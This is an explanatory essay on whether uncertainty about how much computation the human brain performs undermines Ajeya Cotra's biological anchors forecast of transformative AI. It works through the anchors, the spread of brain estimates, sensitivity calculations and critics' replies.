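# Uncertainty in estimates of the brain's computation as an objection to Cotra's biological anchors forecast

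## Where the brain estimate enters Cotra's forecast

Biological anchors is a method of forecasting AI that compares the computation an AI system needs with quantities from biology, mainly the human brain's computation. Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) used it to estimate when a project could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Her median estimate was about 2052. Critics object that nobody knows how much computation the brain performs, and that because estimates differ by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten), a forecast that starts from one of them provides little information about the date.

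How much this objection matters depends on where the brain estimate enters the model and how strongly the result responds to it. Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization that funds work on the risks of AI, and took the brain figure from a colleague, Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy's *Brain computation report* and concluded that about 1e15 (10 to the power 15) arithmetic operations per second are probably enough to match the brain. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview with Filan (2021), Cotra named the brain figure as the most important parameter to get right. Later forecasts share this dependence, since both Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch's GATE set their training requirement by her method, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025).

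### Running a model and training it

A FLOP is one floating point operation, an arithmetic step on two numbers such as an addition or a multiplication. "FLOP" can also mean the total number of these operations, and FLOP/s means the number per second. A computer that runs at 1e15 FLOP/s for 1,000 seconds performs 1e18 FLOP.

Carlsmith estimated a rate, which is how fast a computer would have to be to do what the brain does, at the brain's speed, if someone already had the right software. Cotra needs a total, because a developer pays for a whole training run. During training, a computer runs the model on an enormous number of examples and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, according to how well it did. The FLOP/s needed to run the finished model is its runtime compute, and the total FLOP needed to produce it is its training compute. A model with high runtime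 compute also has high training compute. In Open Philanthropy's *New report on how much computational power it takes*, a summary of his findings, Carlsmith called this relationship central to the organization's interest in the brain.

Older forecasts of human-level AI left out training. Cotra told Filan that in the 1990s Marvin Minsky, Ray Kurzweil and others expected it to arrive once a computer as powerful as the brain became cheap, which they put between 2010 and 2030. She thinks they underestimated the cost of finding the program that such a computer should run. Most of her own model is an attempt to estimate that cost.

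### From a compute requirement to a date

Cotra first asks how much training compute a transformative model would take if researchers had only the algorithms of 2020. Her answer is a probability distribution that, she told Filan, spans about 22 orders of magnitude. She then asks in which year a project could afford that much compute.

Three trends decide the second question. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, a 2022 guide to the model, gives their values:

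- Better algorithms halve the requirement every two to three years, up to a limit that differs from anchor to anchor.
- The price of computation halves about every 2.5 years and levels off after a total improvement of six orders of magnitude.
- Spending on a training run doubles every two years after 2025, until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest country.

These trends determine how much compute a project could buy in a given year and how far the requirement has fallen by then. The probability that someone could train a transformative model by that year is the share of the distribution that lies below the amount a project could afford. Epoch AI lists the results as about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median is 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

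Holden Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* estimates that training a model ten times the size of the human brain, on tasks where each attempt takes days, weeks or months, would have cost roughly a million trillion dollars in 2021, which is far more than the wealth of the world.

The brain estimate enters the forecast only through the compute requirement, not through the three trends. Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, blames the forecast's late date mainly on one of those trends, algorithmic progress, which was much faster than Cotra assumed.

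### From the brain to a transformative model

Cotra starts from a probability distribution for the brain's computation, with a median of 1e15 FLOP/s, a range of roughly 1e13 to 1e16, and a long tail above that. The median corresponds to about one to ten FLOP each time a pulse arrives at a synapse, a connection between two neurons.

She then adjusts her brain estimate in two opposite directions to get an estimate for a machine. A transformative model might need one order of magnitude less compute, because it could do somewhat less than a person can and still transform the economy. But human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones. The examples she gave Filan were cameras, which are bulkier than eyes and resolve less, and solar panels, which convert sunlight better than leaves do but cost far more to make. She also cites a brief comparison by Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who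 advised her, in which human technologies were about one to three orders of magnitude worse than their natural counterparts in energy consumption. She subtracted one order of magnitude and added a couple, settling on a net increase of one. This makes her median for the runtime compute of a transformative model 1e16 FLOP per subjective second.

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much material as a person does in one second (three or four words, when reading). Measuring compute per subjective second corrects for speed, so a model that uses 1,000 times the brain's FLOP/s but also reads 1,000 times as fast counts as the same size as the brain.

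The adjustment, which compares current designs with natural ones, also ties the estimate to 2020, though only loosely. Without it, and barring progress in neuroscience, anyone could have made the basic argument for the brain figure in 1950, when algorithms were far worse, and reached the same number. Cotra conceded to Filan that such a comparison, made in 2010, could not have told her whether to add one order of magnitude or half of one. She therefore used a wide distribution, allowing about three orders of magnitude on either side for the ratio between model and brain, in addition to the uncertainty about the brain itself. So the forecast never treated 1e15 as known, and a good part of the width in her runtime distribution comes from uncertainty about that ratio.

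### The six anchors

Cotra derives guesses at the training compute from six biological quantities, called anchors. She weights each anchor by her probability that the true requirement is close to the guess from that anchor. The table lists the weights and medians in Cotra; Epoch AI lists the weights for the short and long horizons the other way round.

| Anchor | Weight | Median training compute, 2020 algorithms | Effect of a tenfold higher brain estimate |
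|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 1e28 FLOP | about tenfold |
| Neural network, short horizon | 20% | 1e31 FLOP | about 60-fold |
| Genome | 10% | 3e33 FLOP | about tenfold |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 30% | 3e34 FLOP | about 60-fold |
| Neural network, long horizon | 15% | 1e38 FLOP | about 60-fold |
| Evolution | 10% | 1e41 FLOP | no direct effect |
| All six too low | 10% | unspecified | none |

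Anchors that use the estimate for the human brain carry 80% of the weight, and most of that weight is on the three anchors most sensitive to the estimate.

The lifetime anchor is the simplest case. A person takes about 1e9 seconds, or 32 years, to grow from infancy to peak productivity. At 1e15 FLOP/s, the brain performs 1e24 FLOP in that time. That is only about ten times the roughly 1e23 FLOP used to train AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft.

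Cotra thought a median of 1e24 FLOP was far too low for a machine. The language model GPT-3 was trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of reading, and AlphaStar on about 10,000 lifetimes of experience, but neither was transformative. She moved the median up by three orders of magnitude, to 1e27 FLOP, and called the size of the shift somewhat arbitrary.

Cotra then corrected every anchor for the fact that no one had yet trained a transformative model. She argued that if 1e23 FLOP were enough, some company would already have done so. She therefore set the probability of any requirement below that level to about zero, and reduced the probability of requirements between 1e23 and 1e27 by an amount that shrank as the requirement rose. The cut removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median to 1e28. It removed about 10% from the short-horizon anchor and very little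 from the rest. Because the cut depends on what companies could already afford and not on the brain, it limits how much earlier a low brain estimate could make the forecast date.

**Neural networks.** These three anchors receive 65% of the weight. The brain estimate sets the runtime compute, which then sets the number of parameters. In typical networks each parameter accounts for 1 to 100 FLOP every time the network processes an input, and Cotra expected a transformative model to process between 0.1 and 10 inputs per second. She based that second range on the speeds at which people talk, read and react, and on Carlsmith's figure for how often synapses receive a pulse, so his report enters the calculation a second time. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, and she picked about 30. A model that runs on 1e16 FLOP per subjective second then has about 3e14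 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

More parameters require more training data. Her formula is:

training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the runtime compute, P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of data points, where K is about 1,700 and α is about 0.8. Cotra told Filan that she relied mainly on work by Jared Kaplan and colleagues on language models, with wide error bars around it.

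H is the effective horizon length, which is how long a model has to act, in subjective time, before anyone can tell whether it did well. It may be a second for predicting the next word, but it could be years for a skill like the one evolution selected for, learning new things efficiently over months. Cotra split the possible horizons into short (1 second to 17 minutes), medium (17 minutes to about 12 days) and long (12 days to 32 years). The full range spans nine orders of magnitude, and she called H the biggest source of uncertainty in these anchors.

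The medium horizon is the best worked example because it has the largest weight. Its median H is 8.8 hours, or about 3e4 seconds. With 3e14 parameters, the formula gives 1,700 × (3e14)^0.8, or roughly 6.5e14 data points. Multiplying by 3e4 seconds and 1e16 FLOP per second yields about 2e35 FLOP. Cotra's median is 3e34, lower by a factor of six or seven, which is a small gap on a scale of 22 orders of magnitude. She ran whole distributions through the formula, and the median of the result need not equal the product of the midpoints.

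The exponent matters more for the objection. Because P rises in proportion to F, the brain estimate affects both the compute needed to process each data point and the number of data points. Training compute therefore grows as F × F^0.8, or F^1.8. Ten times the runtime compute means about 63 times the training compute, which Cotra rounds to two orders of magnitude. An error in the brain estimate therefore produces an error in the training requirement that is nearly twice as large in orders of magnitude.

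The **genome anchor** also uses a runtime compute of 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, but it takes the number of parameters from the human genome, which holds about 7.5e8 bytes of information. The number of parameters doesn't depend on the brain estimate, so an error in that estimate changes the training compute by the same factor. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon build a network with so few parameters for its runtime compute. She found the anchor more plausible as a guess at how much of a larger network's training would need long horizons.

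The last anchor, evolution, counts the computation in the brains of all ancestral animals since the first neurons. The typical animal was tiny for most of that history, so Cotra used the nematode, a small worm, as her average ancestor. Multiplying about 1e21 animals by 1e4 FLOP/s each and about 1e16 seconds gives 1e41 FLOP.

This product does not include the figure for the human brain, but Cotra told Filan that brain computation features indirectly in the evolution anchor. One well-studied nematode species has about 7,500 synapses, so the nematode estimate of 1e4 FLOP/s again amounts to roughly one FLOP per synapse per second. A critic who thinks that each synapse does a thousand times more computation would have to raise this anchor too, but doubts about something peculiar to human brains would not affect it.

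Cotra reserved the remaining 10% for the case that every anchor is too low. One way this could happen, as she notes, is that the brain is much more powerful than it seems. She thought a reserve of 25% was defensible but could not see the case for 50% or more, since machine learning had already matched some evolved abilities, such as recognizing objects, with vastly less computation than evolution used to produce them. She does not estimate a date for this part of the distribution, and instead assumes that transformative AI does not arrive this century.

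## Why other estimates differ by many orders of magnitude

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith found it plausible that somewhere between 1e13 and 1e17 FLOP/s is enough to do what the brain does. Other authors' estimates range from about 1e12 to 1e43. The highest comes from Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). Whole brain emulation means scanning a particular brain and building a software model so faithful that it behaves essentially like the original.

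Sandberg and Bostrom did not try to settle on one figure. They distinguished eleven levels of detail at which a computer might model the brain. For most of these they multiplied the number of things the computer would have to track by the FLOP per update and the number of updates per second. Five of the levels show the range:

| Level of detail | What the computer tracks | Updates per second | FLOP/s |
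|---|---|---|---|
| Populations of neurons | average activity of 1e8 groups with 1e13 connections | 100 | 1e15 |
| Spiking neural network | 1e11 neurons with 1e15 connections | 1,000 | 1e18 |
| Electrophysiology | voltages, currents and ion channels in 1e15 compartments (small pieces of neurons) | 10,000 | 1e22 |
| Metabolome | 100 chemical concentrations in each of 1e16 compartments | 10,000 | 1e25 |
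| Single molecules | 1e25 molecules | 1e15 | 1e43 |

The last step alone accounts for 18 orders of magnitude, seven from tracking more things and eleven from using shorter time-steps.

Sandberg and Bostrom also report an informal poll at a workshop that the Future of Humanity Institute, their research group at Oxford University, held in May 2007. Opinions varied, but the consensus seemed to be that an emulation would need a level of detail between the spiking network and the metabolome, which would require 1e18 to 1e25 FLOP/s. Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models. Two others thought that early emulations might have to include the states of protein complexes or their distribution inside cells, which would require 1e27 to 1e30 FLOP/s.

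The poll is weak evidence. The published list of participants has only thirteen names, and the institute had invited them to discuss how to build emulations. Carlsmith suspects strong selection effects in the poll, and he thinks the selection for his own interviews may have favored people who expect lower figures.

### Copying a brain and performing its tasks

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computation needed to copy a brain, while Carlsmith estimated how much is enough to perform the brain's tasks by any method. Carlsmith's quantity is the one that matters for Cotra's forecast.

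Sandberg and Bostrom call a model a simulation if it reproduces a system's outward results, and an emulation if it also reproduces the internal processes that cause them. *State of Brain Emulation* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), a review of progress since 2008, illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can imitate the person's style and opinions. Asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it will probably make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it has none.

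A transformative model doesn't need any particular person's memories, but some of the workshop's answers were about capturing what is specific to an individual brain. John Fiala, who proposed the scale of levels, thought this would take at least a spiking network, and other participants thought it would take at least electrophysiology. Sandberg and Bostrom were also asking what the first successful emulation would need. They expected that it might include detail that later ones could drop, because nobody would yet know which details matter.

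Carlsmith uses a device that engineers understand completely to show how much an estimate based on copying a system's parts can overstate the computation needed to match it. Nvidia's V100, a graphics chip, has about 2e10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 1e9 times a second. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked might assume one FLOP per transistor per tick and conclude that matching it takes 2e19 FLOP/s. The chip performs about 1e14 FLOP/s, so the estimate would be too high by a factor of 200,000. The brain's parts don't correspond neatly to transistors, and Carlsmith warns that picking the wrong level of detail could also produce an estimate that is too low.

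Sandberg and Bostrom assume that a brain can be emulated without modeling detail below some level, just as a programmer can think about a computer's bits and ignore its electric currents. They point out that some systems, such as turbulent fluids, have no such level, and that emulating a brain would be infeasible if it had none. Their figure of 1e43 FLOP/s is the computation needed to model a brain molecule by molecule, and they never proposed it as an estimate of the brain's computing power.

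### Counting time-steps and counting spikes

Two people who agree on the level of detail can still reach very different totals if they disagree about how often the computer must update each synapse. One method divides time into short steps and updates every synapse at every step. The other updates a synapse only when a spike, an electrical pulse from another neuron, arrives there.

For the spiking network, Sandberg and Bostrom assumed 1e15 connections, 10 FLOP per update and one update per millisecond. Multiplying these gives 1e19 FLOP/s, but their table lists 1e18. Carlsmith questions that entry because it doesn't seem to fit the method used for the other rows. He instead counts the spikes that arrive at synapses. With 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, each receiving an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, 1e13 to 1e15 spikes arrive per second across the whole brain. At one FLOP per spike, that is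 1e13 to 1e15 FLOP/s.

The results differ by four to six orders of magnitude, mostly because a synapse goes through 1,000 steps per second but receives at most about one spike in that time. Assuming ten FLOP per event instead of one adds another order of magnitude, and uncertainty about the number of synapses accounts for the rest.

Estimating computation by counting spikes makes sense if nothing important happens at a synapse between spikes. This is true in simple models of signaling, and at least one large simulation of the cortex, by Ananthanarayanan and colleagues in 2009, updated its neurons at every step but its synapses only when a spike arrived. But if learning depends on continuous chemical changes inside the synapse, the computer might have to track them all the time. Carlsmith concedes that even one FLOP per synapse per millisecond would mean 1e17 to 1e18 FLOP/s.

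Some of the spread comes only from discrepancies in how estimates are calculated and reported. In an appendix, Sandberg and Bostrom calculate 1.2e18 FLOP/s for a brain of 1e11 neurons with 10,000 compartments each, at 1,200 FLOP per compartment. But 1,200 FLOP covers only one millisecond of activity, as Sandberg later explained in *Energetics of the Brain and AI* (2016), so a full second would take 1.2e21 FLOP. Surveys of the literature also report different figures for the same estimate. For a 2006 calculation by Tuszynski, who treated protein filaments inside cells as computing elements, Sandberg and Bostrom list 1e28 FLOP/s and Carlsmith lists 1e21.

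This makes it hard to learn much from an average of published figures. Sandberg cites a median of 1e18 from AI Impacts, a group that researches AI forecasting. He grants that such collections mix different kinds of operations, but thinks this may not matter much for estimates this rough. However, reports of a single calculation differ by seven orders of magnitude, which suggests that mixing kinds of operations can matter a great deal.

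Agreement among the lower estimates is also weaker evidence than it seems. Carlsmith lists nine authors, from Merkle in 1989 to Tegmark in 2017, who multiplied the number of synapses by an average firing rate and assigned some unit of computation to each spike. Their results range from about 1e12 to 1e17, mainly because they used different numbers for synapses and firing rates. Since all nine used the same approach, a flaw in it would undermine all of their estimates.

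### How much happens inside a neuron

The remaining disagreement is about biology. A neuron receives spikes on its dendrites, which are branching extensions covered in synapses, and from time to time it fires a spike of its own. Nobody knows how much of the process in between matters for the brain's tasks. Carlsmith took models of this process and scaled them up to 1e11 neurons:

| Model of one neuron | Cost of running it | FLOP/s for a whole brain |
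|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial neural network | 1 FLOP per 10 milliseconds | 1e13 |
| Izhikevich model (two equations that reproduce many firing patterns) | 13 FLOP per millisecond | 1e15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model (tracks the flow of ions through the cell membrane) | 120 FLOP per 0.1 milliseconds | 1e17 |
| Deep network that imitates a cortical neuron | 1e7 FLOP per millisecond | 1e21 |
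| Detailed biophysical model of a cortical neuron | perhaps 1e10 FLOP per millisecond | 1e24 |

His best guess is that the Hodgkin-Huxley model is already more than the brain's tasks require, and he expects many computational neuroscientists to agree.

The deep network is the most interesting evidence against Carlsmith's estimate. Beniaguev and colleagues built it in 2020 to imitate a detailed biophysical computer model of a pyramidal cell, a common type of neuron in the cortex. They fed random input to the model's synapses and trained artificial networks to predict its voltage and spikes each millisecond. Simpler networks fit poorly, but one with seven layers of 128 channels each explained 94.6% of the variation in voltage and predicted the spikes very accurately. Carlsmith calculated that this network uses about 2e10 FLOP/s, which comes to 2e21 FLOP/s for a whole brain, about two million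 times his central estimate.

Beniaguev and colleagues traced the difficulty to the NMDA receptor, which makes the effect of an incoming signal depend on the dendrite's existing voltage. When they removed the currents that depend on NMDA receptors from the biophysical model, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough to approximate it.

Beniaguev and colleagues showed that a network of this size is sufficient to imitate the cell, but not that a smaller one would fail. They described the size as an upper bound, thought that a more thorough search would probably find something smaller, and released their data so that others could look. They also set a strict standard by trying to match exact voltages and spike times, while Carlsmith guesses that in many parts of the brain only the rate of firing matters. Simpler models had done well on comparable targets. Poirazi and colleagues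 (2003) used a two-layer network to explain 94% of the variation in another detailed model of a pyramidal neuron, and Ujfalussy and colleagues (2018) reached more than 90% accuracy with a single nonlinear operation in place of all the dendrites. These groups used different model cells and inputs, so their results don't prove that a small network could have matched the cell that Beniaguev and colleagues studied.

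A system can also be hard to predict without doing useful computation. A hurricane, for example, can't do the work of the supercomputer that may be needed to predict it. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed to test for useful computation by teaching a living cortical neuron a task that a network like theirs can do, such as recognizing handwritten digits. Success would be very strong evidence for the high figures, but Paul Christiano told Carlsmith that he was very skeptical that a single neuron could do it.

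Dario Amodei, who advised Open Philanthropy on the question, offered a general reason to expect dendrites to add only modestly to the compute required. He thinks dendrites mostly add up groups of inputs and apply a nonlinear operation to each sum. Because dendrites branch like a tree, there can't be more of these operations than there are inputs. In Carlsmith's example, a neuron that simply adds 1,000 inputs and applies one nonlinear operation takes 1,010 FLOP. Splitting the inputs among ten dendritic branches, each with its own operation, raises this to 1,120. Even with as many branches as inputs, the total grows only about elevenfold.

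The argument works well if the budget already includes one FLOP per synapse per time-step, but it is much weaker if the budget counts only spikes. Very few synapses receive a spike in any given millisecond, so adding 100 or 1,000 dendritic operations at every step could multiply the total by 100 or 1,000. Carlsmith's estimate is therefore most sensitive to dendritic complexity under the counting method that requires the least compute. He considers this complexity probably the largest source of uncertainty about the compute needed to model how neurons fire.

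Sandberg questioned the highest estimates by comparing the brain with existing hardware. The physicist Lawrence Krauss had claimed that a computer with the capacity of the human mind would draw more than 10 terawatts, which implied 4e20 to 1e22 operations per second at the energy efficiency of computers at the time. Sandberg replied that ordinary graphics chips could already recognize and transcribe speech fairly well. If the brain needed 1e22 FLOP/s, a chip that performs 1e11 FLOP/s would have one hundred-billionth of its capacity, and he found it hard to believe that recognizing speech takes so small a share of the brain.

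The fraction is rough, since a faster card he mentions in a footnote ran at 6.2e12 FLOP/s. A chip might also do the job more efficiently than neurons do, but that would help his case about forecasting, because a machine could then do the brain's work with fewer resources than the brain uses.

### What experts take as their starting point

Experts who know this evidence still disagree, and Carlsmith found that their views depend heavily on their default assumptions. Some start from simple models that have had some success and ask for strong reasons to add anything to them. Others start from the full biophysical complexity of the brain and ask for proof that a simplification leaves out nothing important. Stephen Larson, who works on a project to simulate a nematode, recommended planning for the most demanding case until the question is settled.

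Neither side can currently convince the other. Nobody knows what task most of the brain's circuits perform, so nobody can check whether a simplified model still performs it. Experts have also used evolution to argue for both sides. Erik De Schutter, a neuroscientist, argued that evolution works by adding complexity, while two other experts argued that the earliest neurons did something simple and that evolution has mostly recombined simple parts since then. Many of the experts suggested that opinions on the subject, sometimes including their own, depend partly on gut feeling, the tradition a person trained in, or the wish for one's own research to matter.

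Carlsmith replies that how to do neuroscience and how to bet on where it will lead are separate questions. Researchers may be right to build very detailed models, because this could be the only way to discover which details can be left out, but that does not imply that most of the details will prove necessary. Forecasters have to assign probabilities now, and a lack of proof that simple models suffice does not justify putting all the probability on complex ones.

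The reply is sound, but similar reasoning also weakens the case for simple models. They may have succeeded mainly in circuits that happen to be simple, or in places such as the retina where researchers can easily measure inputs and outputs.

Later research has not settled which biological details a faithful emulation needs, and Zanichelli and colleagues still call this a central, unresolved question. Their candidates include specific proteins, direct electrical connections between neurons, the non-neuronal cells called glia, and chemicals that adjust the activity of whole groups of neurons. They propose to answer the question by collecting data on structure, activity and molecules from the same individual worms, fruit flies and young zebrafish.

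They also report simulations on large clusters of graphics chips that approach the scale of a human brain, using simplified neurons. The main hardware limits on simulating mammalian brains are now memory and the speed of moving data between chips, rather than the rate of arithmetic. Computers are thus nearly large enough to run simple models of the human brain, but no one has established whether such models are good enough.

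### The spread that remains

The top and bottom rows of Sandberg and Bostrom's table differ by 28 orders of magnitude, but most of that gap disappears when everyone answers the same question. Carlsmith fixed the question by asking how many FLOP/s it takes to run a model that performs the brain's tasks and has a counterpart for every neuron and synapse, each playing roughly the same role as in the brain. He put 60% probability on the range from 1e13 to 1e17, split evenly at 1e15, with 20% on 1e17 to 1e21, 5% above 1e21, and 15% below 1e13.

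These are rough personal judgments, and he noted that they were still shifting somewhat in the final stages of his work. He also thought the tasks might not require a counterpart for every neuron, since the activity of thousands of neighboring neurons often varies along only about ten dimensions. Dropping that condition would move probability toward lower figures. With the condition in place, he put 80% of his probability between 1e13 and 1e21, a spread of eight orders of magnitude, four of which lie above the range he found plausible.

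## Whether the uncertainty undermines the forecast

Critics who appeal to this spread are making an argument with three premises:

1. The forecast date depends on the brain estimate.
2. Credible brain estimates differ by many orders of magnitude.
3. A forecast is no better than its least certain input.

They conclude that Cotra's forecast provides little information about when transformative AI will arrive.

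The first premise is true of the anchors to which Cotra assigns 80% of her weight. The second is also true, though the relevant spread is closer to eight orders of magnitude than to thirty. The third is wrong as a general rule, because how much an uncertain input undermines a forecast also depends on how sensitive the forecast is to that input. Suppose an investor doesn't know whether she needs $1 million or $10 million to retire. Growing her savings from the lower figure to the higher one would take 47 years at 5% a year, but only one year if they grew tenfold annually.

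The conclusion also mixes two claims, that the median of 2052 is wrong and that the stated range of dates is too narrow. Evidence that the brain computes far more than Carlsmith thinks would make the median too early. Plain ignorance about the brain would only widen the range, and it would make very early dates more likely as well as very late ones. Critics who plead ignorance therefore can't use it to argue that transformative AI is far away, a point that Alexander makes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*

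### How far the date moves

The date depends on the growth of effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms. Alexander gives two growth rates: 3.6-fold a year, which he ascribes to the models of Cotra and Davidson, and 10.7-fold, based on Epoch AI's later data. Under the neural network anchors, training compute grows with the 1.8 power of runtime compute, so the delay from a higher brain estimate is:

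delay in years = 1.8 × log(increase in the brain estimate) / log(annual growth)

| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | Training requirement, compared with 1e15 | Shift at 3.6-fold growth | Shift at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e13 | 4,000 times lower | 6.5 years earlier | 3.5 years earlier |
| 1e16 | 63 times higher | 3.2 years later | 1.7 years later |
| 1e17 | 4,000 times higher | 6.5 years later | 3.5 years later |
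| 1e21 | 6e10 times higher | 19 years later | 10 years later |

A millionfold error in the estimate of the brain's computation moves the forecast date by only one or two decades. The date moves less under the lifetime and genome anchors, by 1.8 years and one year respectively for each factor of ten.

Constant growth is a simplification, and slower growth makes the delays longer. The trends that Epoch AI lists for Cotra's model after 2025 combine to give growth of only about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase adds 4.6 years and a millionfold increase adds 28. Once spending reaches its cap of 1% of GDP, growth comes only from cheaper hardware and better algorithms, and each factor of ten adds about 7.5 years. The brain estimate therefore matters most if AI progress is slow.

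### Cotra's reply

Cotra answers that her distribution for training compute, which spans 22 orders of magnitude, already includes this uncertainty. She told Filan that errors from outside the model probably add less uncertainty than that. She thought people should have been very uncertain before her report and should remain so after it. When Filan raised the possibility of false precision, she replied that her uncertainty ranged from 10 to 80 years, not from one to 1,000.

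Cotra compared her method with extrapolating from how impressive AI systems seem. Some people had told her that AI had automated only 0.1% of jobs and was therefore 1,000 years away. Others thought it had solved vision, hearing and language, so only a couple of years remained. She expected that systematically averaging such views would give a much wider range than her own.

Cotra's distribution could still give too little probability to high estimates of the brain's computation. Carlsmith gave a 25% probability that a model with a counterpart for every neuron and synapse would need more than 1e17 FLOP/s, while Cotra's main range ends around 1e16 FLOP/s.

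By a rough calculation, knowing the brain's computation exactly would reduce the uncertainty in training compute from about 11.5 orders of magnitude to nine. Carlsmith's plausible range of 1e13 to 1e17 adds 7.2 orders, and the horizon length adds nine. These combine to about 11.5 (the square root of the sum of their squares) if the two are independent and the ranges represent similar levels of confidence. With a range of 1e13 to 1e21, the uncertainty would fall from about 17 orders to nine, so the objection is much stronger for anyone who takes the high estimates seriously.

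Cotra later revised her forecast because of inputs other than the brain estimate. Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, put the probability of transformative AI at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median around 2040. In 2020 she had given about 15% by 2036. Her main reason for the change was that a model that automates most AI research might be enough, because faster AI progress would soon lead to the automation of science. Such a model could be smaller than one that does nearly all remote work, and it might need only short-horizon training. She had also underestimated how much compute a dollar bought in 2020 by nearly a factor of ten. Correcting this brings the date forward by as much as dividing the brain estimate by 3.6 would.

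One finding from those two years makes the brain estimate more important. Cotra had assumed that training data grows with the 0.8 power of the number of parameters, but Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that it should grow in direct proportion. Ten times the runtime compute then requires 100 times the training compute, and the delay at 3.6-fold annual growth rises from 3.2 to 3.6 years. A commenter on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* instead took the finding to suggest that evolution may have made brains larger than an efficient learner needs to be, because getting more data would take a longer life or faster senses. A much smaller model trained on plenty of data might then match a person.

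### Bounds on the date

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepts most of the criticisms he has heard and defends the method for the more modest purpose of setting bounds on when transformative AI will arrive. Cotra's model leaves out factors that will almost certainly matter, such as the difficulty of assembling training data, whereas a climate model combines every major factor into a best guess for the temperature. Karnofsky therefore doesn't read the median of Cotra's model as the most likely date.

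Karnofsky reads Cotra's forecast as a soft upper bound on when transformative AI will arrive. The model estimates when a project could afford one very expensive route, a huge training run that relies on trial and error. By then someone will probably have taken that route or found a cheaper one. Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* quotes long passages from Cotra's report that contain the same argument. Cotra expected the model to overestimate the probability of transformative AI in the short term, because of other bottlenecks, and to underestimate it in the long term, because researchers would find other routes.

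Karnofsky gives his own probabilities together with the range he could sympathize with:

| Transformative AI by | His probability | Range he finds defensible |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about 67% | 33% to 90% |

These ranges are wide enough to cover an error of one or two orders of magnitude in the brain estimate. They also suit the decision Open Philanthropy faced. Cotra told Filan that the most important question was whether transformative AI had a probability in the tens of percent within 10 to 20 years. If transformative AI had looked implausible for the next 30 years, the organization would have put more into slow investments, such as work with high school students.

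An upper bound could fail if the brain estimate is much too low. If the brain performs 1e21 FLOP/s, the median requirement of the medium-horizon anchor rises from 3e34 to about 2e45 FLOP. That is about 20,000 times the median of the evolution anchor, which Karnofsky expects to become affordable only by 2100. His argument for 2060 assumes that projects will have more than enough compute by then, so it depends on Carlsmith being right that the highest brain estimates are unlikely.

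### The case for a much higher requirement

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, defend one of those high figures, 1e20 to 1e21 FLOP/s. They start from Cotra's 1e15 and add about three orders of magnitude because a real neuron is far more complex than an artificial one, citing the deep network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained. They add two more because a neuron also computes when it does not fire. They compare counting only the spikes to estimating the size of a file by counting its 1s.

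They present their figure as the upper end of Carlsmith's range, which they give as 1e15 to 1e21. But in his summary for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith gave the plausible range as 1e13 to 1e17, so their estimate is three to four orders of magnitude above the top of his range. He gave figures that high some probability, but he considered lower ones more likely. Beniaguev and colleagues also regarded the size of their network as an upper bound.

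Their brain estimate is at least 100,000 times Cotra's, yet they estimate that training would take 1e30 to 1e35 FLOP, which is mostly below or close to her medium-horizon median. They reject her assumption that a larger network needs proportionately more examples. They consider her lifetime anchor likely to be correct because people learn from one lifetime of experience, and a brain running at 1e21 FLOP/s for about 30 years performs roughly 1e30 FLOP. A forecaster can therefore accept a very high brain estimate and still expect a training requirement like Cotra's.

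Whether the model would be cheap enough to run depends on which estimate of the brain's computation is right, but Cotra's forecast does not cover running costs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume that $2.50 an hour buys about 1e15 useful FLOP/s on Nvidia's H100 chip. A model that needs 1e21 FLOP/s, the high estimate, would then cost $2.5 million an hour, against their target of $25. At Carlsmith's central estimate, it would cost $2.50 an hour and meet the target immediately.

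In "Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely", Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders concede that AI may need far less computation than a brain, and put 80% probability on a requirement within four orders of magnitude of the brain's in either direction. They give a 16% probability to the step that depends on this requirement, which is that running costs fall below $25 an hour by 2043. They multiply this by nine other probabilities to reach 0.4%. Setting it to 100% would raise the total only to 2.5%, so most of their pessimism comes from the other nine, which include doubts about robots, regulation and war.

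### Whether the brain is the right guide

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, thinks that even if we knew the brain's computation exactly, we would not know how much AI needs. In his 2021 dialogue *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, which Karnofsky quotes in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he argues that machines use computation differently from brains. The first successful design might not even have the properties that Cotra's parameters describe. He thinks the brain's software is less than 1% as efficient as is theoretically possible, and he expects researchers to find a much better method than enormous training runs.

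If he is right, narrowing Carlsmith's range would be nearly useless for forecasting. But his argument points toward earlier dates, while critics who stress the brain's hidden complexity usually expect later ones, so the two objections would shift the median in opposite directions.

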